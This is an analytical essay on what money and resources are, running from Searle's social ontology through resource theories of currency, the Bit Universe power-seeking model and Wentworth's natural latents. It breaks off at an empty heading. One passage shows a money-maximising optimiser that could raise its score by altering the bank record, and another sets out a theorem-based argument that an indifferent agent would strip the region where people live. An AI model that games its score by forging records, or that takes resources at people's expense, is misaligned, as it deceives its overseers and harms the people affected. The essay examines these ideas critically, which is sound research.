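The philosopher John Searle explains money by the status that people give to things. His formula is "X counts as Y in C", as when printed paper (X) counts as a ₹1,000 note (Y) in India (C). The status gives the paper a function, such as settling a debt, that it could not perform through its physical structure alone. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle 2003), a debate about this account, Searle points out that the dollar bill in his hand is one object, but that its being a piece of paper and its being a dollar bill are two different facts, so he is in effect describing the same object at two levels.

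Barry Smith objects that most money has no such object. A magnetic trace on a bank's computer only represents the money in an account, and nobody can buy anything with the trace. Searle concedes this but thinks his theory still holds, because a status can outlast the thing or event that created it. The obligation created by a promise, for example, continues for as long as people recognise it, even though making the promise takes only a few seconds. Searle (2017), in *Money*, adds that it is an illusion to think money must be "backed by" something to work.

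Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, in *What is Money?*, argue that incentives can explain everything that Searle explains with status. They imagine Alex, Bob and Carol, who barter on an island where nobody smokes. Alex, who used to trade three shirts for a chicken, announces that he will now trade them for 20 cigarettes instead. Bob and Carol then have a reason to accept cigarettes from each other, because they can spend them with Alex. This gives Alex more reason to accept them. The cigarettes become money even if the islanders never agree that they should count as money.

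A threat can have the same effect. If Alex demands 50 paper tokens from each islander every year and canes anyone who doesn't pay, the islanders will want tokens and may start to use them in trade. They could keep doing this after Alex dies, because by then each of them expects the others to accept the tokens. Smit and colleagues therefore think that paper money is backed by everything that people are prepared to exchange for it.

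They also answer Smith's puzzle about the bank's computer by saying that banknotes are only records too. A fire in a data centre destroys records but no money, and governments replace badly damaged notes for owners who have enough evidence. The comparison isn't perfect, since a note that burns without a trace leaves its owner poorer, whereas a bank can usually restore a file from a copy. Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, in *Cigarettes, Dollars and Bitcoins*, extend the argument and deny that notes, coins, gold or cigarettes are ever money. They think money consists of positions on an abstract scale, which such objects record.

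In *Money as an Institution and Money as an Object*, Guala (2021) defines an institution as a set of rules that people have an incentive to follow as long as others do. People in France drive on the right mainly to avoid collisions, and only secondarily to avoid fines. Similarly, they use euros because they expect everyone else to want euros tomorrow. Guala compares money to a system of points, in which notes and coins mark how many points each person has. A small group whose members trust one another could remember the points instead.

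Critics say such accounts leave something out. Guzmán and Frasser (2023), in *Rules, Incentivization and the Ontology of Human Society*, defend the place of rules against Smit and colleagues. Dayer-Tieffenbach (2010), in *Searle and Menger on Money*, argues that the economist Carl Menger's explanation of money from self-interest cannot account for the rights and duties involved. For example, if a bankrupt firm owes a supplier ₹1,000, the supplier may never buy anything with that claim, but the claim exists and a court would recognise it. Mäki (2021), in *Reflections on the Ontology of Money*, takes a third position, that money is a bundle of causal powers that institutions sustain. This comes close to making money a resource by definition.

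Something's status as money can also differ from its use. Guala and colleagues point out that people recognise one-cent euro coins as money but rarely pay with them, while prisoners have traded with cigarettes, stamps and packets of ramen whether or not anyone regarded these as money. An agent that wants to know what it can buy tomorrow should therefore pay most attention to what others will accept, but it needs a record of legal status to know what others owe it.

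Searle and his opponents agree that nobody could identify money just by examining paper. A complete physical description of a banknote would leave out the attitudes that give the note its status, on Searle's account, or what people will hand over in exchange for it, on the incentive account. They disagree about a broader description that includes the people. Smit and colleagues hold that a description of objects, actions and incentives would cover everything about money, even if it never used the word "money". Searle calls his account naturalistic, because people are animals that evolved a capacity for shared attitudes, but he denies that it is reductionist.

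A record of balances treats a banknote, a pile of coins and a database entry as the same, although they have little in common physically. Physically identical objects can also differ in monetary status, as when the old ₹1,000 notes stopped being legal tender between 8 and 9 November 2016. "Money" is therefore a coarse-graining only of a description that includes people and their institutions as well as the objects. Relative to a description of the objects alone, it is neither coarser nor finer.

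### What makes something a currency

A more formal definition comes from physics. Krämer and del Rio (2016), in *Currencies in resource theories*, define a currency in a way that covers lifted weights and quantum states as well as coins. Let A → B mean that an agent can turn A into B with some allowed operation. A currency is a collection of resources that meets two conditions:

- Order: given any two amounts of the currency, the agent can turn at least one of them into the other.
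- Universality: for every resource in some target set, there is an amount of currency that buys it and an amount, possibly worth nothing, that it sells for.

The first condition makes it possible to give each amount of currency a value. Each target resource A then has two prices:

Cost(A) = the lowest value of currency that buys A,

Yield(A) = the highest value of currency that A sells for.

The yield can never be higher than the cost. Otherwise an agent could buy A, sell it and end up with more currency than it started with, which would contradict the ordering of the currency.

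Suppose a bicycle costs 200 and sells for 120, a guitar costs 150 and sells for 100, and a lamp costs 90 and sells for 40. Someone with the bicycle can get a lamp, because selling the bicycle brings in enough to buy one. Someone with only the guitar cannot get a bicycle. If they could, anyone could buy a guitar for 150 and turn it into a bicycle, so a bicycle would cost at most 150. But the prices don't determine whether the bicycle's owner can get a guitar. Selling the bicycle brings in too little to buy one, but a guitarist might agree to a direct swap.

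When cost and yield are equal for every resource, and some amount of currency achieves both, the prices are enough to answer all such questions. Krämer and del Rio call such a currency "tight", and note that most quantum resource theories have no known currency that is tight for everything they cover.

Two further conditions, independence and fairness, matter for working out how much currency an agent has left after a transaction. Independence means that the agent can change what is in its wallet without disturbing its other resources. Fairness means that the price of a transaction does not depend on how much is in the wallet. Real money often fails the fairness condition. For example, a rich customer may get a discount, and a customer with only a large note may overpay if the shop has no change.

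Whether something is a currency also depends on the operations available to the agent. On 9 November 2016, someone with a bank account could still buy most things with an old ₹1,000 note by depositing it and spending the balance. Someone without an account would have found the note harder to use, especially after 25 November, when ordinary bank branches stopped exchanging old notes for new ones. This was true even if the two people held identical notes and agreed about everything in the government's announcement.

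A currency also cannot measure the value of a resource it cannot be exchanged for. In quantum thermodynamics, work (stored in a lifted weight, for example) can drive many changes, but no amount of it can produce coherence, a definite phase relation between states of different energy. Krämer and del Rio suggest that such theories may need two currencies, one for work and one for coherence.

The agent's knowledge also affects the price. Consider a quantum system with two distinguishable states, 0 and 1, and suppose that the allowed operations never turn a completely random state into a less random one. If the agent knows which of the two states the system is in, the yield is 1 unit of currency. If the agent knows only that the system is in one of them, the yield is 0, because no single allowed operation turns both states into the same state worth 1 unit. The cost of a system specified this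 way is still 1 unit. Similarly, the machine with two pistons had a guaranteed use only for an agent that knew which side the particle was on.

In this theory, even a slight doubt about the exact state reduces the yield to zero. Krämer and del Rio attribute this partly to their choice of currency, which contains only exactly specified states, and suggest using approximate states instead. They conclude that a theory can have many possible currencies and that the user chooses among them. A resource's value in a currency therefore indicates what an agent can exchange it for under given rules, but it may be a poor guide to what the agent could do by using the resource directly.

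### An optimiser told to maximise money

Suppose a firm uses an optimiser, a program that searches for the actions with the highest score, to maximise its money. A purely physical definition of money would work badly. If the score were the number of banknotes in the safe, and the safe held 100 old ₹1,000 notes in November 2016, the optimiser would not have deposited them, because a deposit would have reduced the score from 100 to 0. The firm would have lost ₹100,000 and risked the fine.

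The firm could define money as the number in its bank record, as the amount the bank legally owes it, or as the quantity of goods it can buy. These usually rise and fall together, which is why people can talk about "money" without saying which they mean. Suppose the record says 1,000, the bank owes the firm 1,000, and a basket of goods costs 10, so the firm can buy 100 baskets. The optimiser expects prices to rise tenfold over the next six months, and has three possible actions:

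| Action | Number in the record | Legal claim | Baskets the firm can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the record to 5,000 now | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100, or up to 500 until someone notices |
| Lock the money in a six-month deposit at 50% interest | 1,500 | 1,500 | 15 |
| Change it into a stable foreign currency for six months | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The first two columns count only local currency.

Altering an account record raises the recorded balance without increasing the holder's claim on the bank. Smith describes a similar case in his debate with Searle, in which someone kills the owner of a house and alters the registration documents so that everyone believes the house is his. Smith has the impostor admit, "I count as the owner; but I am not the owner." Searle replies that calling someone the real owner still appeals to criteria that people accept, and that these criteria override their mistaken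 beliefs in a particular case. On either view, a score based only on the database cannot distinguish an earned balance from a forged one, because they differ in how the number got there. An optimiser could find a way to alter the record without any concept of a bank, just as evolved circuits have used physical effects that their designers never described.

The bank does owe the firm 1,500 after six months, but a basket now costs 100, so the firm can buy only 15 baskets. An optimiser that maximises the legal claim would still choose the deposit over the foreign currency. Guala describes how shopkeepers in a hyperinflation ask for dollars, while people keep the local currency mainly for taxes and fines. The currency can survive like this for some time. Smit and colleagues note that Zimbabwe's dollar was still money when inflation ran into the millions, because the government paid its soldiers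 in it, accepted it for taxes and made it illegal to refuse.

Purchasing power is probably closest to what the firm wants, but someone still has to choose the basket and decide where the prices come from. A basket of food would give a misleading score for a firm that mostly buys computing power. Official prices can also mislead. If the government capped the price of the basket at 5, the firm's original 1,000 would count as 200 baskets instead of 100, even if no shop had goods to sell at that price.

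## The Bit Universe: a model in which resources are listed in advance

Someone had to decide what would count as money before the firm could give its optimiser a useful score. A mathematical model of an agent can avoid that problem by starting with a list of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built such a model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to test Omohundro's claim that agents with almost any goal would try to acquire resources. Their main example, the Bit Universe, is small enough to work through by hand.

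### Regions, actions and a list of resources

The model divides the world into n regions. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ and the agent picks an action aᵢ for it. The region's next state depends only on sᵢ and aᵢ, so what happens in one region doesn't directly change the state of another.

The agent also has a pool of resources, drawn from a fixed list R. At each step it assigns some of the pool to the regions, and the resources assigned to a region determine which actions it can take there. Afterwards,

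next pool = resources the agent did not assign + resources the regions return.

The resources a region returns depend on its state, the action and the resources assigned to it, so an action can use up resources, leave them intact or produce more. The list of resources can include anything that makes an action possible. For example, Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest including technologies, which an agent must have before it can turn some resources into others.

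The agent's utility is a sum over regions, calculated from their final states:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent carries out the feasible plan with the highest total. Resources left in the pool at the end have no value to the agent, so resources are useful to it only for the actions they make possible.

In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of m bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where 0 and 1 are two ordered states and X is a disordered one. At each step, the agent can do one or both of these things in each region:

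- burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into X permanently and adds one unit of energy to the pool;
- flip a 0 to 1 or a 1 to 0, which uses up one unit of energy.

Each 1 in region i at the end is worth wᵢ points, where the weight wᵢ is zero or more.

### Four points instead of two

Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. Region h is 0110 and has a weight of 0, so the agent doesn't value anything in it. Region a is 0000 and has a weight of 1. The agent starts with no energy.

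If it uses only region a, it must burn one bit for every bit it flips. The best it can do is X1X1, which is worth 2 points. By burning region h instead, it can get 4:

| Step | Region h | Region a | Energy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0110 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | X110 | 0000 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | XX10 | 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | XXX0 | 1100 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | XXXX | 1110 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | XXXX | 1111 | 0 | 4 |

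If the agent spared even one bit of region h, it would be one unit of energy short and get at most 3 points. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if the agent values every other region, and those regions contain at least m zeros in total, every optimal plan burns all of region h or all but one of its bits. An optimal plan can leave one bit unburned when the number of zeros is odd. With five equally valuable zeros outside region h, for instance, the agent could get 4 points by burning all of h, or by burning three bits of h and the fifth zero.

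The agent strips region h because it has so many uses for the energy. If region a had started as 1110, burning one bit of h would have been enough, and an optimal agent could have left the other three bits alone.

### Three theorems about cheap lunches

To state their results for any list of resources, Benson-Tilsen and Soares define four terms:

- A null action returns nothing beyond the resources the agent assigned to it. Flipping a bit is null, although it is how the agent scores points. Burning a bit is not null.
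- An agent is indifferent to a region if all of the region's states give it the same utility.
- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every step returns at least what the agent put in, and some step returns something new.
- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no resources to begin with. Burning a bit is a free lunch.

A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it needs only resources that the plan leaves unused. A free lunch is compatible with every plan.

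**Theorem 1.** Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its optimal plans. Then at least one optimal plan includes a non-null action in that region.

This shows only that the agent loses nothing by taking the lunch. It might do equally well without it.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and let u be the most value it can get from the other regions without resources from that region. If a compatible cheap lunch in the region would supply the resources for a plan worth more than u in the other regions, then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in the region.

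In the example, u is 2 and burning region h makes a plan worth 4 possible, so the theorem applies. The theorem holds in general because the agent can carry out both the cheap lunch and the plan it supplies with resources, since the lunch doesn't take anything the plan is using. Together they are worth more than u + c, where c is the fixed utility of the region the agent is indifferent to. If a plan has only null actions in that region, the region supplies nothing new, so the agent could carry out the rest of the plan without it, and the rest is worth at most u. The whole plan is therefore worth at most u + c and cannot be optimal.

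**Theorem 3.** Suppose the agent does care about the region, but its utility there can vary by at most Δ. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds if the plan for the other regions is worth more than u + Δ.

For example, let region h start as 1111 with a weight of 0.4. Then Δ is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, and leaving the region alone gives u + Δ = 3.6 points. Burning all of it gives 4 points, so the agent burns it. With a weight of 0.6, leaving it alone gives 4.4 points, so the agent doesn't touch it.

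This last case is an exception to the paper's remark that the agent never leaves region h alone, whatever its values. The proof shows only that if region h has a positive weight, at most one of its bits is 0 at the end. A region that starts as 1111 already meets that condition.

The definition of a cheap lunch is also narrow, because every time step must return at least the resources that went into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Suppose a panel takes 3 units of energy to build on Monday and has returned 5 by the end of the month. If a time step is one day, Monday's step loses 3 units, so the project is not a cheap lunch. If a time step is one month, the project returns more than it takes in, so it is a cheap lunch. The length of a time step is part of the description, and here it determines whether the theorems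 apply. One could probably relax the definition to allow temporary losses of resources that no other region needs in the meantime.

### What follows once the list is fixed

The theorems are correct, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The proofs rely on the same inequality as before: extra resources add feasible plans and remove none. The model's conditions are also explicit, so a critic can ask which of them fails in a particular case.

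The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, announced the paper in *New paper* (2015), describing its subject as strategies that tend to be useful for "most possible ends". Each theorem concerns whether a single utility function meets certain conditions, so the theorems don't show how many possible ends do.

In a simple family of goals, an agent wants region a to match some pattern of four 0s and 1s and gets one point for each matching bit. Region a starts as 0000, so an agent with that target has no use for energy. For each of the other 15 patterns, the agent can reach 4 points with energy from region h but at most 3 without it. So 15 of these 16 goals give the agent a reason to burn bits in region h, although the model doesn't show that real agents' goals are spread evenly over such patterns.

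Benson-Tilsen and Soares then treat region h as the part of the world where people live. They argue that a powerful agent with no preferences about that region would trade with people only while trade brought in more resources than force would. They think the region would be worth stripping, since each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules in plants and other living matter. These figures measure total energy, but a cheap lunch depends on what the agent can collect beyond the resources it uses to do so. As in the box of gas example, the amount of usable energy can depend heavily on an agent's instruments and knowledge.

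Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that no theorem is needed to show that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. He adds that designers choose the weights in the Bit Universe. If they gave region h a high weight, the agent would move resources into it from elsewhere.

However, a high weight is not always enough. Suppose the people in region h want it to stay 0110. With a weight of 0, it ends up as XXXX. With a weight of 2, the agent uses energy from region a to turn it into 1111, which matches only two of the four bits they wanted. The designers would need a utility function that rewards 0110 itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect this to be difficult because human preferences are complicated, but as Thorstad points out, that claim goes well beyond what they prove.

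### Energy without a use

So far, the agent's description has distinguished 0 from 1. Suppose the agent now records each bit only as ordered (O) or disordered (X). Regions h and a both start as OOOO. Burning a bit still turns O into X and adds a unit of energy, so the agent can count exactly how much energy it has and how much more it could get. But it can't calculate its utility, because it records region a as OOOO whether the bits are 0000, worth nothing, or 1111, worth 4 points.

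Energy is also useless at this level, because it can only flip bits, and a flipped bit is still an O. The agent can reach the same arrangements of Os and Xs with or without energy. No goal defined in terms of O and X therefore gives it a reason to want energy, and Theorem 2 never applies to such a goal.

Energy also doesn't help if the agent still wants 1s but can't see them. If all 16 patterns in region a are equally likely, the expected number of 1s is 2 before and after any series of flips. An agent that knew region a started as 0000 could keep track of its flips, but its memory would then record the difference between 0 and 1.

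Another coarse description would record only which bits are 1. The agent could then count its points but not its remaining fuel. For example, 0101 and X1X1 would look the same. Both are worth 2 points, but the agent can raise the first to 3 by burning one of its 0s and flipping the other.

### Fuel in an exhausted region

A finer description can have the opposite effect. Suppose X actually covers two states, P and Q. One tool extracts a unit of energy from P and another extracts a unit from Q, but using the wrong tool ruins the bit. This changes the original rules, under which nobody can get anything from an X.

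Two agents have both tools. One records whether each bit is P or Q, while the other records either one as X. After region h has become XXXX and region a has become 1111, each agent gains access to a new region, 0000, where each 1 is worth a point. The agent that records only X can guarantee just 2 more points, by burning two of the new bits and flipping the other two. The agent that distinguishes P from Q knows which tool to use on each bit of region h, so it gets four units of energy there and adds 4 points.

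Region h is exhausted under one description and a source of energy under the other, although the bits, the tools and the goal are the same. The less informed agent could try the tools at random. If P and Q were equally likely, it would get two units from region h on average. But the same action on the same recorded state would then return energy only sometimes, and the model can't represent such an action because its rules give every action a definite result.

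### Where the list comes from

Alexander Turner objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a big assumption, because they don't explain what resources are or why an agent's utility should depend on them. The point about utility is not quite fair, because utility in their model depends on the states of the regions, and resources matter only through the actions they make possible. But Turner is right that they don't explain what resources are. Their theorems hold for any list of resources, so the theorems can't help anyone decide what to put on it.

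The rows of bits don't determine the list either. Thorstad describes the Bit Universe with a different rule, under which the agent can burn only 1s, and 0s are already spent. Under that rule, 0110 holds two units of fuel instead of four, and 0000 holds none.

Turner's approach does not use a list and measures power from an agent's states and actions alone. Thorstad notes that most later theorems about power-seeking build on Turner's model. Tarsney objects more generally that theorems which depend on substantial assumptions about the environment give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations. He mentions Benson-Tilsen and Soares's regions and rules for how resources grow as examples of such assumptions.

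The list can be partly defended, because regions in this model can affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources. Once someone has divided the world into regions, the list must therefore include whatever the agent can get in one region and use in another. Energy has to be on the list because burning bits in region h makes flips possible in region a.

The division into regions is still a choice. Suppose someone redescribes regions h and a as a single region of eight bits. The agent's best plan still burns the same four bits and gets the same 4 points. But the agent is no longer indifferent to the region that contains those bits, and there is no other region where it could use the energy, so none of the three theorems applies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that independent regions are "not entirely realistic", since physics has no built-in boundaries between parts of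 the world.

### An agent outside its world

The agent in this model doesn't occupy any region, so it has no body to protect and no hardware to run on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this separation unsatisfactory because it makes self-preservation and self-improvement awkward to study. They suggest some workarounds, which they admit are "somewhat ad hoc". One rule could represent death by taking away all the agent's useful actions if certain regions entered certain states. Another could represent computing power by letting the agent act only once every hundred steps until it acquired a particular resource.

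Computing power is on most lists of resources, but this agent has no use for it, because the model assumes that the agent finds the best plan. Searching for that plan would take a lot of work even in the example with two regions of four bits. In each region, the agent can burn one of four bits or none, and flip one of four bits or none, which makes 25 combinations. With two regions there are 625 combinations per step, and over five steps 625⁵, or about 10¹⁴, before excluding those that break the rules. An agent that had to search through them would have a reason to want a faster computer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest extending the model to agents with limited abilities, for which computing power might be a convergent goal without anyone adding it to the list.

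## Unit positions in a strategy game: resources as what still matters later

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had to write their list of resources themselves. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued in *Abstraction, Evolution and Gears* (2020) that such a list can be derived from how the world changes over time. In his example, the strategy game StarCraft, players gather minerals and gas and spend them on buildings and fighting units. A player can usually get units to any part of the map within minutes, so the units' present positions have little effect on what the player can do much later, but the stock of minerals still matters. Wentworth thinks people call something a resource partly because it has this lasting effect on an agent's options.

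### From noisy surroundings to a summary

Let X be the detailed state of some system, such as a transistor in a computer chip. X affects distant things only through the noisy, unobserved variables around it, such as the motions of nearby atoms, which drown out most of its detail. A few microns away, whether the transistor is on or off still matters, but its exact voltage does not. Wentworth writes f(X) for the summary of X that still affects distant things. For the gravitational pull of one star on another, f(X) is the first star's total mass, momentum and position, without the detailed motion of its plasma.

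This f is a level of description, because it groups together all states with the same summary. An agent whose goals concern only distant things has no reason to prefer one state of X to another with the same f(X). Agents with very different distant goals will therefore try to control the same few quantities, and may compete for them. Wentworth presents this as a form of instrumental convergence. The argument holds only for goals that do not directly involve X or its immediate surroundings.

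He then replaces distance in space with distance in time. X is now the present state of the whole game, and f(X) is whatever part of it governs the actions available in the far future. A StarCraft player can tear down a building and rebuild it elsewhere, or replace lost units. The only lasting effect of either is a smaller stock of minerals.

### One tank and two stocks of minerals

In a small model of the game, a player has one tank, in either the west or the east of the map, and either 50 or 100 minerals. The tank takes three minutes to cross the map and counts as being where it started until it arrives. The player can buy marines at any time for 50 minerals each. There is no opponent and no mining.

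| Start | Options after 1 minute | Options after 3 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|
| West, 100 | Tank in the west; 0, 1 or 2 marines | Tank on either side; 0, 1 or 2 marines |
| East, 100 | Tank in the east; 0, 1 or 2 marines | Tank on either side; 0, 1 or 2 marines |
| West, 50 | Tank in the west; 0 or 1 marine | Tank on either side; 0 or 1 marine |
| East, 50 | Tank in the east; 0 or 1 marine | Tank on either side; 0 or 1 marine |

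Let O_T(s) be the set of outcomes the player can bring about T minutes after state s. A summary f is sufficient at horizon T if

f(s) = f(s′) implies O_T(s) = O_T(s′).

The stock of minerals is sufficient when T is 3 minutes or more. When T is one minute, it is far from sufficient, because the two states with 100 minerals have no outcome in common.

From three minutes on, a player with 100 minerals can do everything a player with 50 can, so by the inequality for larger sets of options, 100 minerals are at least as good as 50 for any goal that concerns only the later outcome. The tank's positions can't be ranked this way. At one minute, being in the west helps some goals and hurts others, and after three minutes it makes no difference.

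Suppose crossing the map also costs 10 minerals. A player who starts in the west with 100 minerals can no longer end up in the east with two marines, so position matters at every horizon. From three minutes on, though, it matters little, because a player with 110 minerals and a tank in the west can do everything that a player with 100 and a tank in the east can. Position is then worth at most 10 minerals. If the player also mines 50 minerals a minute for 40 minutes, those 10 minerals are less than half a per cent of the roughly 2,100 available by the end.

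### Why some summaries work better than others

We could also group the four states by calling "West, 100" and "East, 50" red and the other two blue. This coarse-graining is legitimate and has as many cells as the one that records the stock, but the colour does not determine whether the player has enough to buy two marines, at any horizon.

Recording a player's mineral stock works as a summary because a tank can cross the map and come back, whereas spent minerals are gone. If an uncrossable river divided the map and every player's stock returned to 100 each minute, the tank's position would be the better summary. People can describe the game however they like, but its rules determine which short descriptions are enough to work out a player's later options, which is a good answer to the claim that all levels of description are equally arbitrary.

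Physicists have used the same idea to choose macrostates. Schulman and Gaveau, in *Coarse grains*, start from the complaint that no law of nature defines the cells, since one observer might blur positions over a millionth of a metre and another over a hundredth of that. Their remedy is to put two states in the same cell if the system moves quickly from one to the other. One of their measures of how far apart two states are is

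D² = −ln P(x, t | y),

where P(x, t | y) is the probability that a system now in state y will be in state x after t steps. They set an upper limit on D² for states that the system can't reach in time.

One test case is a particle that wanders around a ring of 50 sites. Over 10 steps, it can't reach sites more than 10 places away, so sites that far apart belong in different cells. Over 1,000 steps, D² ranges only from 3.87 to 3.96, very close to the value of ln 50 ≈ 3.91 for a particle that is equally likely to be anywhere, so the whole ring could count as a single cell. Similarly, the tank's two positions merge into one cell at long horizons, while the two stocks of minerals remain in separate cells.

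*What Is a Macrostate?* gives the observer a larger role. The observer chooses some variables to watch and groups histories together when they give the same probabilities for the future of those variables. The resulting states are the coarsest that predict the chosen variables as well as possible, and they meet the requirement for an MDP that the chess encoding without ranks violated. Suppose the observer of a StarCraft match watches only the number of marines, and the player buys one at random moments whenever there are enough minerals. The rules of the game then require the observer to track the stock of minerals too, but not the tank's position. The initial choice of variables is needed because a description that puts every state in one cell predicts itself perfectly but is useless.

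A quantity can also last without being a resource. StarCraft players choose a faction and keep it for the whole match. The Zerg have cheap, weak units and the Protoss have expensive, strong ones. The choice affects a player's options to the end, but neither faction's options include all of the other's. For the summary to measure a resource, larger values must also give larger sets of options. Wentworth suggests that Turner's POWER would rise with the summary in this way.

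### How information fades

Wentworth later developed the argument about distance in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Over a long enough chain, any information that does not pass through perfectly is lost completely. Suppose each person passes on a yes or no correctly nine times out of ten. After n people, the final answer matches the original with probability

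½(1 + 0.8ⁿ).

That is about 55 per cent after 10 people and 50.1 per cent after 30, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Any part of the message that everyone passes on without error arrives intact, however long the line is.

*Distributed Decisions* applies this to a problem in the theory of agents. Coherence theorems connect the consistent use of resources with the pursuit of a goal, so they might help an observer recognise an agent inside a physical system. But the observer would first have to identify the resources without assuming that an agent is using them. Quantities that carry information over long distances are natural candidates, because physics alone determines what they are.

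### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the best-developed version of these ideas. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who describe the same world differently but make the same predictions about two parts of it, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, which the agent infers instead of observing directly. Alice wants to be sure that her variable follows from Bob's, whatever his turns out to be.

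A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H(Λ | X) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after observing X.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. It can be measured almost exactly from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and two chunks far apart have almost nothing else in common. Money may be another example. In late 2016, watching either of two Indian shops would have shown fairly well whether people still accepted old ₹1,000 notes, and given that fact, most other details of the two shops were unrelated.

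The main theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's variables both mediate between X₁ and X₂. Alice can then guarantee that hers is a function of his if and only if hers is also redundant, meaning that the information in it is present in both X₁ and X₂. If hers is redundant, Bob's variable determines it, because a mediator must contain everything X₁ and X₂ share. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ as his variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂. Alice's variable is then a function of his only if X₁ alone determines it, and the same argument applies to X₂.

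Bob can describe the gas molecule by molecule, but he can't explain how its parts are connected without including enough to calculate the temperature. If his variable is also natural, it and the temperature determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions that allow small errors, which matter because few real variables meet the conditions exactly.

### The tank again, at three horizons

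The game shows when such a variable exists. Let X₁ be the state now and X₂ the state some time later. The stock is either 50 or 100 and doesn't change. The tank switches sides at random and has a one-in-five chance of being on the other side a minute later. A latent variable could record only the stock, or both the stock and the tank's current position.

If Λ is the stock alone, redundancy holds exactly, and the mediation error is the information that the tank's present position gives about its later one. If Λ includes the present position, mediation holds exactly, and the redundancy error is the uncertainty about that position that remains after observing the later state. In bits, the errors are:

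| Time between the two states | Error with stock only | Error with stock and position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1 minute | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 10 minutes | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

The description should include position at one second and can safely omit it at ten minutes. At one minute, neither candidate comes close to meeting both conditions. The dynamics determine a clear level only when some quantities last and the rest have had time to scramble, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call timescale separation.

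The theorem also doesn't establish the claim about resources, because it concerns what an agent can predict, while a resource concerns what an agent could do. A real player soon spends the minerals, so it may be impossible to infer the starting amount from the state ten minutes later. The stock would then fail the redundancy condition, even though it widened the player's options throughout. It seems likely that resources are often natural latents under a suitable model of agents' behavior, but that would require a further proof.

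### A repaired proof

The definition of redundancy above is strict. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a weaker, "stochastic" version, in which one part of the world need not reveal Λ but must contain everything the other part could reveal about it. A reader of their work gives the example of a cold bathroom, where the temperature affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. If the two always go together, checking the person's skin after seeing the mirror adds no information about the temperature. Neither signal gives the exact temperature, even though temperature is the variable that explains both. Each shows only the coarser fact of which side of the mirror's fogging point the temperature is on.

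In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a proof that such a coarser variable always exists to a comparable approximation. One step was invalid, and they could not repair it. A new proof, verified by the proof checker Lean, followed in August 2026. It shows that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, and other contributors have since reduced that factor to 96. A stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits therefore guarantees a deterministic one with an error below 0.1 bits. The factor of 1,771 would have allowed an error of 1.8 bits, which is large enough to make the result useless for a variable with only two values.

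### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem is about agents that already agree on what they predict. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a much broader claim about the world. According to Wentworth's short summary, most human concepts summarise what is relevant far away, and a wide range of minds would arrive at approximately the same concepts. If so, people and very different agents would probably recognise many of the same resources.

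*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis, partly because agents with different instruments may not agree on the observations. In Jaynes's story, a chemist who knows of only one kind of argon would summarise a box of gas by its volume, pressure and temperature. A chemist with a Whifnium piston would add the proportion of A2 in each half. With the wall in place, this proportion lasts as long as the box does and determines how much work the second chemist can extract. The first chemist's summary omits it, however long that chemist waits.

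The two chemists may still end up with the same summary. An agent that can't see infrared light can build a thermal camera, and an agent that expects to need new kinds of fuel has a reason to look for differences it can't yet detect. The theorem does not settle how similar agents' summaries become in practice, which is an empirical question.

### Goals and rivals that make details matter

Some goals concern exactly the details that f(X) omits. If a player wants the tank to be in the west one minute from now, only its current position matters and the minerals are useless. If the player instead wants the tank to spend as much of the next hour as possible in the west, a tank that starts in the east loses three minutes, which is 5 per cent of the hour. Over a day, the same three minutes are about 0.2 per cent. A goal about local detail can therefore undermine the argument over a short horizon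 and hardly affect it over a long one.

Even an agent that cares about a tiny detail may have no use for tracking it. If an agent wants to predict where one particular gas molecule will be tomorrow, the molecule's present position won't help, because collisions will have made it irrelevant long before then. The best available prediction still comes from the usual summary, such as the gas's volume and temperature. Whether a detail is worth tracking therefore depends on both whether it lasts and whether anyone wants it. People can also care about a level of description that has little to do with later options, as in Stuart Armstrong's example of a bucket of water.

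An opponent poses a more serious problem for the StarCraft example. Suppose the opponent will attack the player's western base in one minute. The base survives if the tank is there, but if the tank is in the east, the player loses the base and its income for the rest of the match. The player's options an hour later then depend on where the tank started, even if the starting stocks were equal. A summary of the present state must therefore include unit positions whenever an opponent can exploit them in time. Wentworth's claim about positions is best understood as a rule for quiet periods, when a player has time to move units before anything irreversible happens.

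### Chaos and cryptography

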